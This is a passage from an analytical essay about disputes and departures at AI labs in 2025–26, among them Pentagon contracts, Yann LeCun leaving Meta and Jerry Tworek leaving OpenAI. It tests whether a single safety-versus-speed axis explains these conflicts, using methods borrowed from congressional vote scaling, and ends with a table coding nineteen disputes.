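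Critics doubted the protection these clauses offered. The weapons clause applied only where law or policy already required human control, and the surveillance clause referred to existing law, which did not clearly cover Amodei's example of purchased data. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claim about surveillance "misleading at best". On 2 March OpenAI added language prohibiting deliberate tracking of Americans, including with commercially acquired data. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman told staff the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

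Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware work in OpenAI's robotics division, resigned on 7 March. She wrote that surveillance without judges' oversight and killing without human authorization were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). She also wrote that AI has an important role in national security and that she planned to keep building AI for physical machines. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI hardware leader resigns after deal with Pentagon* quotes a later post in which she called her objection "a governance concern first and foremost" and said such deals were too important to rush.

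Kalinowski complained about haste in signing a contract, which is different from haste in developing AI, so her complaint does not by itself place her at the cautious end of the safety-speed axis. OpenAI could have negotiated with the Pentagon for six months while training new models as fast as its chips allowed, or signed in a weekend while pausing all training. A longer negotiation might have satisfied her if it produced clear limits, but it would not have satisfied someone who opposed any sale to the military. Altman had already admitted to rushing before she left, and OpenAI had amended the contract, so an apology for the haste was evidently not enough for her.

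### Letters from the staff

The public letter "We Will Not Be Divided" was about the uses themselves. Employees of Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to keep refusing permission for domestic mass surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without human oversight" (quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). The letter grew from about 225 signatures to nearly 900, and some employees of the rival labs also supported Anthropic in a court filing (Fortune, 2026). The organizers wrote that they were looking for common ground and that signers probably held diverse views, so a signature on the letter, like one on the July petition, is little evidence of the signer's views on pace.

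Google nevertheless agreed in April to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Under the agreement, the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording did not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that blocked lawful uses. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, which he called "shameful".

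Close to 600 employees signed a letter against Google's deal when news of it leaked, and the number later reached about a thousand. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the company had never clearly told staff it was negotiating. The researcher, who had been proud of "doing AI for good", was also upset that improvements to the models might now help to harm people. Better communication would address the complaint about secrecy but not the one about harm.

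This time Google did not give way. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power and that Google had closed internal mailing lists where people used to organize. Google could also point out that most of its competitors had accepted similar terms, and that Anthropic had suffered badly for refusing. Some researchers still had influence elsewhere. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that they complicated Anthropic's later attempts to reach an agreement with the Pentagon, and that OpenAI's staff had affected the company's lobbying.

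The safety-speed axis explains differences between whole companies reasonably well. Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for caution, rejected advertising and the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI accepted both, and Google and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. Perhaps people who worry about AI also tend to be selective about customers. But four companies are a small sample, and commercial interests explain part of the same pattern. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and software developers, so refusing advertisements cost it much less than it would have cost OpenAI, which had an enormous number of free users to pay for.

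### When safety means every harm

A defender of the one-axis reading can reply that these are all safety disputes because manipulative advertisements, erotic chatbots accessible to children and weapons that choose their own targets could all hurt people. Insiders also use "safety" this way. The Intercept (2026) quotes Altman calling OpenAI's limits on surveillance and the use of force two of its "most important safety principles".

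The reply is partly right about autonomous weapons. Amodei objected that the technology was not ready, and people at the cautious end of the axis also want to wait until a system is reliable. But more capable and reliable AI would make it easier to watch everyone, so progress would strengthen his objection to surveillance even as it weakened part of his objection to autonomous weapons. A scale that measures willingness to wait can therefore represent his concern about readiness but not his objection to surveillance.

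If "safety" covers every harm, the axis can describe both, but it loses much of its ability to predict. Suppose Ana wants to slow AI development because she fears that people will lose control of superintelligent systems. She might oppose OpenAI's adult mode for the sake of children, not care about it, or even prefer that the company's engineers work on erotica, since they would then have less time to build autonomous agents. Her place on the original scale doesn't predict which of these views she holds. Under the broader meaning, an observer can call her objection to adult mode a safety concern, but only after she has objected. That label also puts her on the same side as investors who wanted the engineers back at work on agents.

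Under the broader meaning of safety, nearly everyone in the Pentagon dispute falls at the same end of the scale. Anthropic refused the terms to protect civilians, soldiers and civil liberties. OpenAI accepted them with what it called more guardrails than any earlier classified agreement, and argued that the people defending the country needed the best tools. The Pentagon excluded Claude as a danger to national security, and the appeals court's majority found "ample support" for that conclusion. Some of these claims may be self-serving, but all of them are about preventing harm. Counting only the sincere or important ones requires deciding whose account to believe, and that judgment, rather than the scale, then separates the parties.

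Under the narrower meaning, the axis does not apply to most of this dispute, because neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon was trying to speed up or delay the next model. They disagreed about whether a supplier may forbid uses that the law allows. A libertarian who wanted AI as fast as possible could support Anthropic on that question because they disliked government surveillance. Someone who shared Jacob Coxon's objection to private companies gambling on everyone's behalf could want a much slower industry and still think that elected officials, not Amodei, should have the final word.

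## Research taste: which work deserves the computers and the people

A lab that has decided what to sell still has to decide what its researchers should try next. Research taste is a researcher's judgment about which problems and methods are promising enough to deserve people and computing power. Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he looks for ideas that are simple, beautiful and correctly inspired by the brain. He said belief in such an idea sustains a researcher when experiments contradict it, since a bug can make a good idea fail. This persistence has probably saved some good ideas, but it also makes disagreements hard to end, because a researcher who still believes in a method after a bad experiment is unlikely to drop it when a colleague wants the same chips.

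In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that every month or two he and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, rank about 300 projects for a research staff of about 500. Researchers try to make "backroom deals" for chips, and Chen finds it hardest to tell a team that OpenAI can't fund its project for now. In a podcast interview from the spring of 2026, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki said OpenAI reserves a large share of its computing power for the methods he expects to scale best, even though the same chips could slightly speed up many smaller projects.

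Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power and ten ideas, and it takes 50 units to tell whether an idea is good. If the lab gives each idea ten units, it learns nothing about any of them. If it gives two ideas 50 units each, it learns about those two, but the people behind the other eight have no results to show that the choice was wrong and can only argue from taste.

Familiar methods also have the advantage of a track record. Language models have improved fairly predictably with more data and computing power, so researchers can use small training runs to estimate what a huge one will achieve, which they can't yet do for a new method. Chen said that OpenAI's bet on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was very unpopular at first because the existing training methods were working so well. The bet succeeded, but people rarely give interviews about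 unpopular bets that failed, so this success is weak evidence that labs should back more unpopular bets.

### Yann LeCun and Meta

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. He joined Meta in 2013 and founded its research lab, FAIR. On 19 November 2025 he told staff in a memo that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). He wrote on Facebook that the startup would continue the "Advanced Machine Intelligence research program" he had pursued for several years (quoted in Channels TV, 2025).

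LeCun has long argued that large language models can't reach human-level intelligence. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the ones before it. In talks from 2023, he argued that their mistakes accumulate. If each token has an independent chance *e* of introducing an error the model can't recover from, an answer of *n* tokens avoids such errors with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. When *e* is one in a thousand, that probability is about 90% for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000 tokens, and one in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens.

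The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions now hold up poorly. Reasoning models can notice a mistake and go back, so a wrong token doesn't necessarily ruin the answer. In his spring interview, Pachocki described models that had moved from competition problems to research-level mathematics, where a solution can be very long and a single wrong step can invalidate it.

LeCun's other main argument is that people learn most of what they know about the world by watching and acting in it, rather than from text. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and taken in some 20 megabytes a second through the eyes, or about 10¹⁵ bytes in total. The text used to train a large language model came to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, roughly a fiftieth as much. The comparison is suggestive, but bytes are a poor measure of useful information, since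 most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before. Children born blind also learn to reason well.

LeCun calls his alternative a world model, which Smith (2025) describes as a system that understands physics and keeps a lasting memory. It would learn largely from video, by predicting an abstract summary of what happens next instead of every pixel. Similarly, a person who sees a glass slide off a table can predict that it will break without predicting the shape of each piece. The system could then predict the results of several actions and choose the one that best served its goal. LeCun set out the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), three years before he left Meta, so he did not invent the technical disagreement to explain his exit.

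Meta moved in the opposite direction. In June 2025, after its Llama 4 language models had a disappointing reception, it paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Wang took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which absorbed FAIR. LeCun, who had reported to Meta's chief product officer, now reported to Wang. In July, Mark Zuckerberg made Shengjia Zhao, a former OpenAI researcher, the division's chief scientist, while LeCun remained chief scientist only of FAIR. In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division, some of them at FAIR, but spared the group building its most advanced language models.

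In November LeCun explained his departure politely, writing that many uses of his research lay outside Meta's business and that an independent company could give it a broader effect. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup* notes that Meta would remain a partner. By January 2026 he was blunter, telling the Financial Times that some people at Meta would prefer him not to tell the world that language models were a dead end for superintelligence. He said of Wang, "You don't tell a researcher what to do." So control mattered as well as taste. It's hard to know whether he would have stayed under Wang with a generous budget for world models, but he would still have had his main objection under a different boss with the same plans for language models.

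The safety-speed axis explains little of this dispute. LeCun told The Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S.", and he had rejected the 2023 call for a pause. These views put him near the fast end. Meta, his employer, was spending enormous sums to catch up in a race to superintelligence, so it belongs there too. If anything, Wang was more worried than LeCun. In March 2025 he had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper about preventing rivals from racing to dangerous AI. On this axis, Wang would be the cautious one in the dispute, even though Zuckerberg had hired him to speed Meta up.

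LeCun could say that he left because Meta had chosen the slow approach to building intelligent machines. That would make him an advocate of speed, but Wang could say that world models are the slow approach. Both wanted to build intelligent machines, but they disagreed about how to do it.

### Jerry Tworek and OpenAI

Jerry Tworek led the work behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. He announced his departure on 5 January 2026, according to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026). In a message to his team, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*, he wrote that he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI".

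Tworek explained what made such research hard in a podcast interview that month, summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. He said companies have to keep showing strong results to hold on to users and justify the cost of their chips. Teams have fixed responsibilities, which makes it difficult to work on anything that spans several teams. Pay is so high that researchers don't want to risk their jobs on long-term research that might fail, a worry that Altman also raised about Musk's ranking of researchers. As a result, Tworek said, all the large labs were improving the same architecture, the Transformer, which underlies nearly all large language models. He wanted to try other architectures and to work on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while people use it.

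OpenAI was turning toward ChatGPT at the same time. On 1 December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" and moved resources to improving the chatbot, delaying projects that included AI agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). The Financial Times later cited ten current and former employees who said resources had shifted from long-term research to ChatGPT (summarized in TechBriefly, 2026). Chen disputed this, telling the newspaper that foundational research still took most of OpenAI's computing power and investment. He had also told Core Memory that exploratory work used more computing power than training the finished models did.

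Both sides could be right about their own part of the company, because a lab can spend most of its chips on research and still refuse one researcher's project, particularly if "research" mostly means larger versions of what already works. The American Bazaar reports that OpenAI repeatedly rejected Tworek's requests for resources, which led to a stand-off with Pachocki, the chief scientist, who thought the existing language-model architecture more promising. This account is second-hand and more dramatic than anything Tworek has said himself. If it is accurate, Tworek lost mainly because Pachocki disagreed with him about method, although running ChatGPT also made chips scarcer.

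Pachocki's public reply supports that reading. He said he was "a little confused" by people who left to pursue continual learning, because OpenAI was already working on it. He argued that language models had been able to learn from instructions and examples in their prompts since GPT-3, and that more training would make them better at it. Tworek wants learning that lasts beyond the prompt. A model that learns from its prompt can follow a company's style guide while the guide is in the prompt, but the model itself does not change. With the kind of learning Tworek has in mind, it could still follow the style next month without the guide. Pachocki may be right that better use of prompts will make this unnecessary. Neither man could settle the question beforehand, which is why Pachocki's control over computing power mattered so much.

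Tworek had once benefited from such a decision. In an August 2026 interview reported by 许, in *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化* ("Former OpenAI research vice president: human researchers have two years left"), he credited the success of the reasoning models partly to leaders such as Pachocki, who gave them computing power at the crucial moment. The same interview attributes the long dominance of the Transformer to the difficulty of testing alternatives. New architectures were hard to code, and even those that worked on a small scale needed approval for far more chips, so many ideas were abandoned before anyone had tested them properly.

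Tworek and Jan Leike both wanted chips for work that would not help the next launch, and both left after failing to get enough. But a single axis of patience, with safety researchers and long-range researchers together at one end, would not fit Tworek, who was patient about results but wanted AI to advance very quickly. He complained that OpenAI had moved too slowly and let Google catch up. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports that his new company aims to be "the most automated AI lab in the world", starting with its own research. He told his August interviewer that cutting an experiment from a month to a day would be a thirtyfold acceleration. This is the automation of AI research that worried the signers of the July petition.

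Tworek's dispute with Pachocki also comes unusually close to passing the agreement test without guesswork. OpenAI's goal was a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Pachocki said in the spring that the company was on track. In August Tworek expected human researchers to matter for at least two more years, or until about August 2028. The two men expected similar progress at about the same time but disagreed about which method would produce it.

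### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, an investor who had worked on AI at Apple. The founders wrote that safe superintelligence was their "entire product road map" (Fortune, 2024). SSI would sell nothing before then, so that short-term commercial pressure could not distort the work. In the same statement, they promised to advance AI's capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, which places them at both ends of the safety-speed axis.

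Sutskever's taste deserves attention because his record is so good. Tworek recalls him telling OpenAI's staff in early 2019 that the route to AGI was to train a huge model on all the data they could get and then apply reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The large labs later did this. But in December 2024 he told a conference that the first step would run out of data because there is only one internet. In his interview with Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said that AI was returning to an age of research, though with much bigger computers. He doubted that making current systems 100 times larger would transform them, because they generalize far worse than people do.

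A smaller lab has an obvious reason to say this, since it can't compete on size. Sutskever answered that SSI had raised $3 billion and that larger rivals spend much of their computing power serving customers, so the gap in computing power for research is smaller than their budgets suggest. He may be right, but SSI has released no product that would let outsiders judge.

Gross left SSI on 29 June 2025 and joined Meta. Sutskever announced the departure on 3 July, writing that Gross's time at the company "has been winding down", according to Neowin's *Ilya Sutskever officially named Safe Superintelligence CEO, shuts down acquisition rumors*. Meta had reportedly tried to buy SSI before hiring him, and Neowin guesses that he received an offer too good to refuse. Gross praised the team and wrote that he expected "miracles to follow", as quoted in CTech's *"I expect miracles": Gross hails Safe Superintelligence's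 future as he joins Meta*. Neither man described a disagreement, but people tend to be polite in farewell posts, so there may have been one.

He may have moved for money, for a larger role, or because he preferred building products, and nothing on record shows which is more likely. Judging by his employer, the axis would not have predicted a move from a lab founded for safety to one racing to catch up. But helping to found SSI was never good evidence of how cautious he was, just as Jacob Coxon's job in pretraining was poor evidence that he wanted speed.

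### Lin Junyang and Qwen

Lin Junyang was the technical lead of Qwen, the family of AI models that the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download and adapt. According to Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen's Tech Lead*, he resigned on the afternoon of 3 March 2026 and announced it on X early on 4 March, Chinese time. His post, quoted in Caixin's *In Profile* (2026), read "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." Yu Bowen, who led the later stages of the models' training, left the same day.

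Lin gave no reason for leaving in his farewell, and Alibaba had not explained his departure when eWeek published *Alibaba’s Qwen Tech Lead Steps Down After Major Model Push* (2026). TechNode (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that his lab was planning to reorganize its model teams. In *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, Willison (2026) thought the departure was triggered by the appointment of a researcher from Google's Gemini team to run Qwen, but said he had not confirmed this.

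A dispute over a reorganization can be about research taste. LatePost, the Chinese business outlet behind much of the early reporting, described a plan to split a team that had built models from start to finish into separate groups for different stages of development and types of model. Researchers disagree about whether the people who first train a model should work closely with those who refine it, and the answer affects what they can try. But bringing in an outsider to run the team would also change who was in control, as with Wang's arrival above LeCun. Resources may have been another grievance. Qwen staff told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that Lin's leadership had mattered especially because the team had so little to work with, KrASIA reports. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, took the departure seriously enough to meet the team within about 12 hours of the announcement.

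None of these accounts mentions a dispute about danger or the pace of AI development, so Lin's exit doesn't support the idea that a single safety-versus-speed axis explains such conflicts. It is weak evidence that research taste does, because we don't have his own reasons for leaving. His exit also suggests that a lab in Hangzhou can lose its technical leader in much the same way as one in California, where the argument between doomers and accelerationists is far more prominent.

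### How technical forecasts affect views on pace

Research taste and views on pace partly overlap, because judging which methods will work involves forecasting when powerful AI will arrive. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that scaling up language models will produce superhuman AI within five years, and Ben thinks the chance is 60%. Both think that superhuman AI, if built this way, would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe. Ana therefore puts the risk from this route over the five years at 2%, and Ben puts it at 12%. Ben has six times as much reason to worry, but also six times as much reason to try to win the race.

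Now suppose Ben signs a petition to slow down language-model development, and Ana sees no need to. Then their lab proposes spending most of its budget on a giant new language model. Ana votes against it as a waste. Ben votes in favour, because he thinks someone will build such a model anyway and wants his own lab to get there first. Ana is on the fast side of the petition and the slow side of the budget vote, and Ben is the reverse, so the pair fails the stable-order test. The difference in their technical forecasts explains both results. As a defender of the axis could point out, Ana's budget vote wasn't really about caution, so anyone who infers her views on safety from her votes on spending will get them wrong.

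LeCun resembles Ana. He opposed both a pause and his employer's bet on language models. But his doubts about language models don't fully explain his calm, because he expects machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually by another route. He also believes designers could build goals and safety limits into a system that plans with a world model, whereas he considers language models inherently hard to control. Someone who agreed with him about language models but didn't trust those limits could be very frightened of world models.

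Doubting the current method lowers a person's expectation of danger only if they also think nothing better will replace it soon. Tworek does not think that. When reinforcement learning turned out less powerful than he had hoped, he pushed his forecast back only slightly, and in January he still expected AGI by 2029. Sara Hooker told Fortune (2026) that building ever larger models was bringing diminishing returns, so she co-founded Adaption Labs to build systems that adapt more cheaply. Sceptics of scaling may have little interest in racing to build the largest language model but still be eager to build something else first.

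Sutskever is the clearest example of someone whose forecast affected his view on pace. He told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person was perhaps five to 20 years away. He had originally wanted SSI to release nothing until it had superintelligence, but said he might change that plan if the wait turned out to be long. He also saw value in letting people experience powerful AI as it developed. Only the first of these reasons depends on when he expects the technology to arrive.

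Caution can also shape research taste. Leike's team wanted computing power for research on controlling future systems because its members feared what those systems might do. In a dispute like that, the safety-versus-speed axis and research taste would predict the same sides. One way to separate the two explanations is to imagine giving the losing researcher the chips without changing any launch dates. That would have given Tworek much of what he wanted from OpenAI, but it would have done almost nothing for David Robinson, who objected to the company's hurried launches.

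## How many dimensions the disputes have

Six lines of division may reduce to fewer than six dimensions. If the people who want caution are always the people who distrust the chief executive, one score per person predicts both attitudes. Political scientists developed a method for working out how many scores per person they need for legislatures, where the same members vote on record hundreds of times.

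In a spatial voting model, each legislator has a preferred position and votes for whichever of two options is nearer to it. On a single line, that is the option on the legislator's side of the midpoint between the two. If the options are at 2 and 6, the midpoint is 4, so a legislator at 3 votes for the option at 2 and a legislator at 5 votes for the option at 6. This midpoint is the threshold in the strong version of the one-axis reading. In two dimensions, legislators are points on a map, and a line across the map separates the two sides. Researchers add random error because real people don't always vote for the nearer option.

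Votes don't fully reveal positions. Options at 3 and 5 produce the same votes as options at 2 and 6, because both pairs have their midpoint at 4. Similarly, someone who knows only which employees opposed a launch can't tell whether they wanted a week's delay or a ten-year ban.

In *Patterns of Congressional Voting* (1990), Poole and Rosenthal applied a model of this kind to every recorded vote in the US Congress from 1789 to 1985, except nearly unanimous ones. They found one major dimension, which in modern times runs from liberal to conservative, and at times a less important second one. The second dimension mattered in the mid-twentieth century, for example, when civil rights divided northern from southern members of the same party. One dimension correctly classified about 83% of individual votes in the House, and adding a second raised this to only about 85%.

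Part of the 83% is easy to get, because a guess that everyone votes with the majority was right about two thirds of the time. Proportional reduction in error corrects for this:

(baseline errors − model errors) ÷ baseline errors

The baseline makes 33 errors per 100 votes and a one-dimensional model makes 17, so the reduction is 16 ÷ 33, or about half. On this measure, a score of 1 means no errors, 0 means no improvement on guessing, and a negative score means worse than guessing.

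Guessing that all six OpenAI directors voted to dismiss Altman produces two errors. Predicting the votes from the safety-speed axis produces one error if D'Angelo belongs at the fast end, for a score of 0.5, and none if he was privately cautious, for a score of 1. One man's unknown opinion can change the score that much, which is a good reason not to take such scores seriously for small groups.

### How a good fit can mislead

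A model that fits many disputes taken together can still fail on one of them. Suppose a lab of 100 people has two disputes. The first splits the staff 60 to 40 and the axis misplaces four people, for a score of 0.9. The second splits them 90 to 10 and the axis misplaces 12, for a score of −0.2. Together, the baseline makes 50 errors and the axis makes 16, for a score of 0.68, even though the axis did worse than the baseline in the second dispute. Something similar happens in Congress. *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered* found that the single dimension visible across a whole Congress often disappears within individual bills, and that most major bills involve more than one dimension. Predicting a particular boardroom vote is like studying a single bill, so an axis that fits the organization's disputes overall may not help.

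Parties can also make politics look simpler than people's opinions are. Party leaders press members to vote together on matters they privately disagree about. Majority leaders also decide what reaches a vote, and they have reason to hold back bills that would split their own side. In 2014 John Aldrich, Jacob Montgomery and David Sparks tested the effect of party division alone by simulating legislators whose opinions varied along several dimensions. When the two simulated parties were far apart, the usual methods made their votes look nearly one-dimensional, because party membership predicted almost every vote. Analysing each party separately helped to recover the hidden dimensions.

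The same remedy is worth trying on AI companies. People who talk cautiously disagree among themselves about a good deal, though they can look like one party from a distance. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki writing that "the idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd". Two days later Jacob Coxon gave a similar warning when he announced that he was leaving Anthropic, while Pachocki was still directing research at OpenAI.

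The mathematics also doesn't show what its dimensions mean. LegBranch's *Polarization is an output of our process* criticizes scholars for treating every vote as ideological, including fights over patronage and votes that a party stages for tactical advantage. Similarly, the order of OpenAI's insiders in 2023 could reflect either caution or distrust of Altman.

Legislators at opposite extremes sometimes vote together against a compromise that is too radical for some and too timid for others, which could also cause errors in the model's results. Daniel Kokotajlo and Meta both opposed OpenAI's conversion, but Meta did not object that the conversion would make OpenAI too slow, so a defender of the single axis would struggle to explain their opposition this way.

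### Divisions that reinforce and divisions that cross

Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan argued in 1967 that Western European party systems grew out of four old conflicts: the centre against the regions, the state against the church, landowners against industry, and employers against workers. These conflicts combined differently in different countries. Two of them reinforced each other where devout people were also mostly rural, because the same people were on the same side in both. Religion and class divided people differently where many workers were devout, so workers who opposed each other on schools could still be allies on wages.

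In 1970, Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor proposed a measure of how much two divisions cut across each other. It is the share of all pairs of people who are on the same side of one division but on opposite sides of the other. The share is 0 when both divisions split people into the same two groups, and about half when two even splits of a large group are unrelated.

OpenAI's six directors form 15 pairs. One possible division separates the cautious directors (Sutskever, Toner and McCauley) from the rest. Another separates those who had lost confidence in Altman (the same three and D'Angelo) from Altman and Brockman. Only the five pairs that include D'Angelo match on one division and differ on the other, so the measure is five out of 15, or one third. If D'Angelo was cautious too, the measure is zero, and no vote by that board could have shown whether caution or distrust was responsible. Murati's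 complaint matters so much because she distrusted Altman but had not sided with Sutskever's team over computing power.

### What reaches the press

Outsiders hear about only a selected set of disputes inside AI organizations, even though researchers have no party whip as legislators do. An employee has to leave or protest, give a reason, and interest a reporter, and fears about the end of the world tend to interest reporters. *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»* ("Jacob Coxon, 27, who left Anthropic throwing 'bombs'"; Nikitas, 2026) lists ten scientists who resigned and warned about AI. The summary above the article gives their concerns as safety, transparency and commercial pressure, which is already three lines of division, but the list includes only people who issued warnings.

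Axios covered other departures as stories about talent. *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, was leaving Google for OpenAI, and that the Nobel laureate John Jumper was leaving for Anthropic. In August, Axios wrote that Thinking Machines had lost a fourth co-founder within a year, a researcher named Weng who was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI that improves its successors. Jumper's move could instead have been reported as a choice of caution over speed, and Shazeer's as the opposite, but there was little evidence for either reading.

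Selection can also happen inside a single story. The open letter of June 2024 was mostly about the right to criticize AI companies, but Kokotajlo also told reporters that OpenAI was racing recklessly. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the news coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this.

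Disputes that employees win without resigning may be the hardest to see. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, October 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe one. Outsiders might never have known about it without those messages.

The press probably favours resignations that fit a familiar division, somewhat as party leaders do when they choose which votes to hold. But nobody controls the press's agenda as a majority leader controls a legislature's, and reporters like a power struggle between billionaires at least as much as a safety warning. Press selection therefore exaggerates the importance of the safety-speed axis in lists of departures, but may understate it in coverage of boardrooms and courts.

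### Nineteen disputes

Nobody can scale these disputes as Poole and Rosenthal scaled Congress, because hardly anyone's side is public in more than one or two of them. The table is a cruder comparison, limited to disputes in which an insider's reason is public and there is enough evidence to say what each side wanted. It leaves out Mrinank Sharma, Daniel Gross and Lin Junyang, who did not explain why they left, and Ryan Beiermeister, whose case depends on a disputed accusation. The staff letter and the vote to dismiss Altman have separate rows because different people chose sides in each.

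"Yes" means that the result favours the one-axis reading, "No" that it counts against it, and a dash that there is too little evidence. A question mark means that a reasonable person could code the entry the other way. The rules are:

- Prior views: "Yes" if people's earlier views on pace predict their sides better than guessing that everyone took the more popular side.
- Stable order: "Yes" if the same people line up in the same order in another dispute.
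- Demands: "Yes" if the protesting side mainly wanted delay or precaution in developing AI.
- Agreement: "Yes" if the dispute would probably have ended had both sides agreed about pace.
- Best fit: the division whose removal would most likely have prevented the dispute.
- Evidence: strong if it includes testimony or private documents from both sides, moderate if it rests on public statements or detailed reporting, and weak if it depends mainly on one side's account or on unnamed sources.

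| Dispute | Prior views | Stable order | Demands | Agreement | Best fit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk and OpenAI's other founders, 2017–18 | No | – | No | No | Control | Strong |
| Project Maven at Google, 2018 | – | – | No | No | Commercial strategy | Moderate |
| Gebru's paper at Google, 2020 | No? | – | No | No | Fair process | Moderate |
| The split that produced Anthropic, 2020–21 | Yes? | – | No? | No? | Control? | Moderate |
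| The board's dismissal of Altman, 2023 | Yes | Yes? | No | No | Candour | Strong |
| The OpenAI staff letter, 2023 | No? | – | No | No | Loyalty? | Moderate |
| Computing power for Leike's team, 2024 | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes? | Safety-speed | Moderate |
| Aschenbrenner's dismissal, 2024 | – | – | No? | No? | Loyalty? | Weak |
| OpenAI's conversion, 2024–25 | Yes? | – | No | No? | Control? | Moderate |
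| Cunningham and OpenAI's economic research, 2025 | – | – | No | No | Commercial strategy? | Weak |
| LeCun and Meta, 2025 | No | – | No | No | Research taste | Moderate |
| ChatGPT's adult mode, 2025–26 | – | – | No? | No | Commercial strategy | Moderate |
| Tworek and OpenAI, 2026 | No | – | No | No | Research taste | Moderate |
| Zoph and Thinking Machines, 2026 | – | – | No | No | Loyalty? | Weak |
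| Advertising in ChatGPT, 2026 | – | – | No | No | Commercial strategy | Moderate |
| Pentagon contracts at OpenAI and Google, 2026 | – | – | No | No | Commercial strategy | Moderate |
| Coxon and Anthropic, 2026 | – | – | Yes | Yes? | Safety-speed? | Moderate |
| Robinson and OpenAI, 2026 | Yes? | – | Yes | Yes | Safety-speed | Moderate |
| Three dismissed OpenAI researchers, 2026 | Yes? | – | Yes? | No? | Loyalty? | Weak |

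The safety-speed axis fits best in three of the 19 disputes. Commercial strategy fits best in five, loyalty in four, control in three, candour or fair process in two, and research taste in two. Eight of these judgments are doubtful. The count for the safety-speed axis would fall to two if Coxon's real objection was to private companies making the decision, and rise to seven if the founding of Anthropic, Aschenbrenner's dismissal, OpenAI's conversion and the dismissals of October 2026 were all fundamentally about pace.

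The October dismissals could be classified in two ways. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three researchers alleged that OpenAI had punished them either for being outspoken about safety or for working with outsiders. The first reason would move the row to the safety-speed axis, while the second fits loyalty better. The Thinking Machines row has a different problem, which is that none of the six divisions covers money. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic staff could expect large payouts from share sales much sooner than staff at younger labs.

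Counting every harm as a safety matter makes the axis too broad to predict much, as the example of Ana and the adult mode suggested. It would add Maven, the Pentagon contracts, advertising and adult mode, bringing the total to 11 of 19 disputes, a majority, if the doubtful cases are also coded generously.

These totals are not rates for the industry, because the disputes are not a random sample. Of the 19, 14 involve OpenAI, partly because a lawsuit made its files public and partly because reporters watch it closely. Anthropic has only one row of its own, perhaps because its staff quarrel less or quarrel in private.

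The columns are more informative than the totals. People's demands count against the axis in 15 disputes, and the agreement test does so in 16. Their prior views support the axis much more often, in six of the 11 disputes with enough evidence. In four of those six (the founding of Anthropic, Altman's dismissal, the conversion and the October dismissals), cautious people took the same side, but the dispute was probably about something other than safety versus speed.

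All four quarrels arose at OpenAI, and reinforcing divisions, in which people split along the same lines on several issues, would explain them. By 2023 many of OpenAI's cautious people also distrusted its leaders, so a person's views on pace predicted their side fairly well even when the dispute was about honesty or control. The one-axis reading therefore predicts who will object at OpenAI better than it predicts what would satisfy them. Even this is uncertain, because prior views favour the axis in as few as two or as many as eight of the 11 disputes, depending on how the doubtful entries are coded.

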